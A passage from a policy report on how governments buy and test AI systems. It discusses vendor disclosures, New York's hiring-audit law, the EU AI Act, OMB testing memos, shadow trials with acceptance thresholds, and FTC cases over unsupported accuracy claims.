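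Some buyers don't press for technical details. A finance specialist at one city said, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem. That is a sensible question, but buyers need results to answer it. Others did want technical details, especially about training data, though both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies might lack the expertise to interpret them. Lacking anything better, agencies often look for general certificates such as SOC 2, which covers a company's security controls, not the accuracy of its AI.

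Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work better as conversation starters than as evaluations. Even a vague answer can prompt a useful question. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a city could ask who the reviewers are and how many errors they catch. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it felt safe with the agency and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on their sheets alone, and recommend adding independent audits, pilots and ways for governments to share their experience.

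This is good advice for a city with staff who can hold that conversation. But the evidence for it is participants' accounts of their own dealings, and the study did not follow purchases to see whether talking produced better information. The conversation also has to happen before the contract is signed, while the vendor is still trying to win the sale.

Most sheets in the GovAI system contain no results, so even an expert buyer usually can't use them to judge a product. Buyers are formally free to refuse a product because its sheet leaves the result blank. Whether they can do so in practice depends on local rules, since many of the reviewers in the Johnson study could only advise.

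### New York's hiring-audit law

A law that makes everyone disclose should help if honest vendors fear losing business to silent ones. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, tests that idea outside public procurement. Employers may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

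Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. That does not prove that the rest were breaking the law, which covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools are covered and need not disclose a decision that they are not, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

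The city's own checks were not much help. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The audits that employers do publish contain numbers, which is an improvement on most GovAI sheets. The main one is the impact ratio:

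impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

A ratio of 1 means the tool selects both groups at the same rate, but the ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses good workers. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large enough audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that the law's minimum requirement is this kind of comparison between groups, so an employer could comply without learning how accurate its tool is.

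The ratio can also miss bias. For tools that give each applicant a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and all of them are men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticise the measure in *Local Law 144* for missing such differences elsewhere in the range of scores, and found that it could also fail on real recruitment data. They work for Holistic AI, an audit firm, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

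Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that an audit may leave out some historical data if the summary discloses the choice. The rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including what recruiters do with the scores. Two employers using the same software could therefore publish ratios that are not comparable. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify the reliability of the data as another difficulty. They sell software for these audits, so they have an interest in more auditing but also practical experience of it.

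New York's law makes it easy in principle to refuse a tool, since an employer must not use one without a current audit. But many employers publish no statement, and an accurate statement about selection rates doesn't show whether the tool works. A public agency that copied the law for fraud detection could end up with a system that wrongly accuses people in every group at the same high rate.

### Britain's transparency records

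Britain puts the duty to publish on public bodies instead of vendors. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a department publishes a record of each qualifying tool it uses, describing what the tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how it performs. Government policy has required this of central departments since February 2024, but no statute does. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. That is a small number for a rule that covers every central department, though it does not show what share of the tools that needed a record had one.

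The records could still help other buyers. A council considering a product could read how it had performed for a department, which is better evidence than a testimonial. But a record of a tool already in use comes too late to help the department that bought it choose. Any performance figures the department has not measured itself also come from the vendor, so they may be wrong even though they have been published.

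### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act goes much further, because its disclosure rules cover accuracy. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for identifying people remotely by their faces and for deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act places duties on providers, who are usually the vendors, and on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

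Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A face search company that knew its software was less accurate on dark or blurred images would have to warn buyers. It would have to give results for particular groups and details of its training and test data only "when appropriate".

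The Act's definition of intended purpose, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, also includes "promotional or sales materials and statements". Of these rules, this comes closest to tying a capability claim to a test. A company that tells police its software identifies suspects would find it hard to argue later that it intended the software only to suggest leads.

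However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level and requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics, but it doesn't prescribe which ones. A vendor might therefore declare that its fraud detector is 95% accurate and leave out the false positive rate. Technical standards could close that gap, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

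It is also unclear how often anyone but the vendor will check a declared figure before a sale. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems may need outside assessment. The provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance. Regulators can investigate later, after the buyer has had to choose.

The Act includes rules meant to address one of the GovAI vendors' complaints. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthens the duties of companies that supply models or components for someone else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

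#### Can officials use the information?

The EU AI Act covers the people who read disclosures more fully than the other regimes do. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design and supply a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency deploying the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

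Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Training about automation errors only partly helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator, and the Act sets no level of performance that overseers must reach. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for reducing the bias asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, while the agency controls the workload, office rules and blame that lead staff to follow a machine.

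For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police from this check where it considers the requirement disproportionate. When police search recorded images, such as security camera footage, a stricter rule bars them from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. That rule would forbid an arrest like the one Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in Kentucky, if his account is true, whatever accuracy the vendor had declared.

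Training requirements have become weaker. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, and under the amended text they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The EU argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies. But even well-written instructions will be of little use to an official who cannot tell a false positive rate from a false discovery rate.

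#### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here, partly because the standards were not ready. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling copies of the same model. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A benefits agency that buys an older product in 2028 may therefore have to wait two years for an accuracy statement that a newer product would include from the start.

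Once the duties apply, agencies will have stronger grounds for refusing a product. Article 26 forbids public bodies from using a high-risk system if they find that it is not registered in the EU's database. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. But Article 13 does not require bidders to provide a system's instructions for use during a tender. An agency that first reads them on delivery may discover that the vendor never tested the product on cases like its own. If the contract does not make that a reason to cancel, the agency may still owe the full price.

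## What can stop a system being used beyond its proven reliability?

An agency can avoid paying for an unsuitable product by testing it on the agency's own cases before the contract becomes binding. It can also tie payment to results, rely on the law against false advertising, or limit what staff may do with the output. None of these measures requires the seller to disclose its product's weaknesses, but someone has to collect evidence that the seller does not control.

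### Testing on the agency's own cases

In a shadow trial, the system processes an agency's real cases, but operators decide them as usual without seeing its output. Reviewers later compare the system's flags with what turned out to be true. Nobody loses a payment because of a wrong flag, and the flags cannot influence the decisions that reviewers use to check them.

Before the trial starts, the agency should set an acceptance threshold, the lowest result at which it will take the product. Suppose a benefits agency would be happy with 80% precision but would reject 50%. Reviewers investigate a random sample of *n* flags, and the product passes if at least *k* are correct. If its true precision is *p*, then:

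chance of passing = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* flags from *n*.

| Flags reviewed | Correct flags needed to pass | Chance that a 50% system passes | Chance that an 80% system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 40 | 27 | 2% | 2% |

Forty flags are therefore enough to tell a good system from a poor one with little risk of error. Telling 80% from 90% with equally little risk would take about 200 flags.

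Reviewers must be able to determine whether each flag was right, which is easier for a benefit claim than for a gunshot. New York's police classed only 18% of ShotSpotter's alerts in June 2023 as confirmed or unfounded. At that rate, reviewers would need about 220 alerts to get 40 clear answers, and those 40 might not be typical, because a shooting that leaves casings is easier to confirm. To estimate sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system flags, reviewers also have to check some unflagged cases.

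A trial can change a decision if the agency is willing to act on the result, as Amsterdam did when it dropped its welfare model. But the result goes out of date when the vendor updates the software or the cases change, so an agency should repeat the trial after it buys the system.

### Payment by results and the right to leave

An agency could contract to pay the full fee only if independent reviewers find that at least 80% of a sample of the system's flags are correct. The vendor would then lose money if its claim was too optimistic. New York deducted money from ShotSpotter's fees, which shows that a city can enforce a performance guarantee, although that guarantee rewarded false alerts.

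A contract that pays for precision alone can reward a system that misses most fraud. The hypothetical fraud detector from the first section could reach 100% precision by flagging only the ten most obvious frauds and missing the other 90. The contract should therefore also set a minimum sensitivity.

A vendor could also fairly object that precision depends on the base rate, which the vendor does not control. To address this, the parties could agree on a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false positive rate, and recalculate the expected precision whenever the base rate changes.

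The agency also needs the right to end the contract if the product fails. Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts and the rule "no test, no renewal". They argue that provisions such as independent audits could have exposed the errors in MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system. Exposing the errors might not have been enough, because the Michigan agency's managers had already ignored warnings from judges and their own head of policy. A contract that suspended the system automatically after a failed test would have made the result harder for them to ignore.

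### What US federal agencies must do

Two April 2025 memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require US federal agencies to test AI systems. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers the use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. An agency that cannot inspect a product's inner workings must use other methods, such as sending it queries and observing the answers.

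Agencies must also assess a high-impact system's likely effects and have someone who was not involved in developing it review that assessment. They must monitor the system, train its operators and offer appeals where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. The memo exempts small, short pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

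In the companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to test proposed products before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must allow regular evaluation afterwards. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined, that closely resemble real cases and that the vendor cannot see. Vought also encourages agencies to pay for performance and to make vendors restore the previous version if an update fails to meet the standard.

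These rules address many of the weaknesses in the city purchases that Johnson and colleagues studied, but they do not bind cities or states. At the police chiefs' 2025 conference, speakers recommended both memos to local departments, according to Police1's *IACP 2025 Quick Take*. M-25-21's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only human-written rules. A federal agency could therefore run a system like MiDAS or Robodebt, which followed fixed rules, without having to meet the memo's testing requirements.

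Both memos were still on OMB's published list in June 2026, and neither had been replaced. In December 2025, OMB had added M-26-04, which concerns large language models and what the administration calls "unbiased AI principles". It requires vendors to supply documents that include accuracy and bias benchmark scores, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Those scores are more than most vendors gave the GovAI Coalition, but they are not based on an agency's own cases.

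The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has gone further with a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the clause combines advance notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Buyers need these because a new model can make an earlier test irrelevant. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

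### Did agencies comply?

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs met the April 2026 deadline by completing the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawing four others from deployment. The Department of Energy avoided the deadline by reclassifying its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had published no update.

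A completed entry is weaker evidence than a test result because it is an agency's own statement that it followed the rules. The label determines whether an agency has to test a system at all. A changed label is not necessarily an evasion, since an office assistant may well have no part in decisions about anyone's rights. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies across the government classed 12% of about 3,600 AI uses as high-impact in 2025. They exempted another 110 that the rules presume to be high-impact, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

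Homeland Security used this exemption for 46 systems, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers find people to arrest. The department said ELITE's output was limited to address data and was not a principal basis for decisions. But an address can determine whose door officers knock on, so an error could still do serious harm.

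The department did classify Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint matching app, as high-impact. Immigration agents had been using it since May 2025, but by January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeals process.

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that ICE had moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on its safeguards, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited in size and length. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond.

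Agencies can also treat human review as a reason not to test a system. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains that such tools would be exempt from the requirement for testing before deployment. Ben Green fears something similar, that a promise of oversight can make an unproven system acceptable. The personnel office's argument holds only if officials review the evidence independently, and the exemption removes one chance to check whether they do.

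Lack of capacity explains some of the gaps. Langevin (2026) warns in *Who Governs Government AI?* that small agencies may struggle to set up even basic procedures. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first list of AI uses until March 2026. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office that they could not say why earlier lists had not appeared because of missing records and staff turnover.

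### When is a sales claim illegal?

Consumer protection law can punish a false claim even if the buyer never tested the product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The law treats some praise as "puffery", sales talk so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. SoundThinking's description of its patrol software as a "best-in-class deployment system" is probably puffery. Clearview's claim "100% accurate across all demographic groups" is not, because a test could prove it wrong.

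A company must also have a reasonable basis for a checkable claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of getting the evidence. If a company advertises that "tests prove" a claim, it must have tests that prove it. A vendor that makes a claim without enough evidence can therefore break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true.

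This rule puts the cost of testing on the vendor, who can usually afford it more easily than a small police department can. But it may encourage vendors to replace numbers with vague praise. An agency can counter that by writing the number it needs into the tender.

### Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces

Evolv Technologies sold AI weapons scanners to schools as a faster and more accurate alternative to metal detectors, saying they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged the scanners had missed weapons and set off alarms for laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, according to the complaint, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student's attacker had brought into school. Officials then increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

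Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The settlement order prohibits misleading claims about its products and required it to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order did not give other customers, such as hospitals and stadiums, that right. The company said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether its scanners improved security.

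New York learned how precise the scanners were by testing them in the subway in the summer of 2024. Police said the scanners produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans, so at most 12 of 130 alarms, or 9%, were correct. The trial took about a month, whereas the FTC brought its case 17 to 32 months after the affected schools had signed their contracts.

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software is used in home security products, of claiming without evidence that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that the images came from only about 100,000 people and that the company had used technology to create variants of them. The settlement bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing. It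 imposes no fine and gives customers no right to leave their contracts.

Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and the company settled in September 2024 while denying wrongdoing. For five years it must either explain how it defines and calculates such figures or have an independent auditor support them. It paid no penalty, and the settlement did not give hospitals a right to end their contracts.

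A hospital could hardly have checked that rate itself. If reviewers find no severe errors in *n* summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate below one in 100,000, they would therefore need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A buyer shown such a low rate should ask how many outputs the company examined and who decided which errors were severe.

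The FTC continued to act against unsupported accuracy claims after the change of administration in January 2025. That April it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general writing. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could write fake reviews, citing the administration's AI policy. That order was not about accuracy claims, so cancelling it did not weaken the rule that such claims need evidence. Neither case involved a product for police or benefits agencies.

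### Limits on what officials may do

Corroboration rules can also keep a weak output from deciding a case, whatever the vendor claimed, by requiring other evidence before an official acts. Detroit agreed to such a rule for facial recognition searches when it settled with Robert Williams, and the judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky found that the Constitution imposes a similar rule.

The other evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect at the scene, has to be independent of the match, so a line-up built around the software's candidate is not enough. Courts can enforce the rule only if they know that police used a face search.

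A 2022 Virginia law shows how hard such rules are to write. It barred local police from using a face match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. This forces officers to find other evidence, but it may also keep the judge from learning how they identified the suspect. The law also required an algorithm to have a "true positive" rate of at least 98% in a NIST test, a figure that does not count false matches.

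With a ban, no one has to decide how much accuracy is enough. Bans suit tasks that a system cannot perform, but they also block useful searches, such as those that police say have helped them identify victims of child exploitation. They are hard to enforce. Officers in Alameda, California, kept using Clearview after their city banned face recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin and San Francisco had got around their cities' bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them.

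Liability makes someone pay for the harm a system causes. It gives an agency a reason to check the system's outputs, but only to the extent that injured people sue and win. If one in 100 wrongly accused claimants won $10,000, each wrong accusation would cost the agency $100 on average, which might be less than the cost of a proper investigation.

Vendors often limit their liability in the contract. An agency can ask for an indemnity, a promise that the vendor will cover claims caused by the product's errors. This puts some of the cost on the company that knows most about those errors, although the vendor will probably argue that the official misused the output. People harmed by a system can sometimes sue the vendor directly, as claimants did over MiDAS. A new EU directive holds software makers liable for defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, property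 damage and lost data, so a wrongful arrest or stopped benefit usually wouldn't be covered.

### Cost, delay and tests that vendors learn to pass

Testing costs small agencies proportionately more than large ones. A police department that gets six face matches a year would need almost seven years to collect 40. States could test products for all their local agencies, and Kim and Kesari point out that joint purchasing already offers a way to share the cost. They also describe how San José assesses the risk of each proposed purchase and reserves its full review for risky ones. The city does this with existing staff and no separate budget.

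A shared test can reveal a bad algorithm, but not how well a product works with one town's records or an unusual camera installation like Roseville's. Small departments would still have to verify each output that could lead to an arrest.

Delay can also do harm when a tool works. An agency that spends a year evaluating a good fraud detector loses the money it could have saved, and a city that delays a working gunshot alert system may miss someone who is bleeding. This is a strong argument against requiring a full outcome study for every product, but a weaker one against a shadow trial, which may take only weeks in a busy office and lets staff work as usual. An agency could also start with uses where mistakes are easy to correct, such as choosing which files a caseworker reads first, and require stronger evidence before staff use the tool to stop a payment.

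Finally, vendors may learn to pass the test without improving the product. OMB tells agencies to check whether vendors have trained their systems on known test data. Keeping the data secret helps, but a vendor that receives the same cases every year can learn them. Companies that use human reviewers, as ShotSpotter does, could also assign their best staff during a trial. The agency can make both tactics harder by sampling from routine work the vendor has already completed, so the vendor does not know in advance which outputs will be tested.
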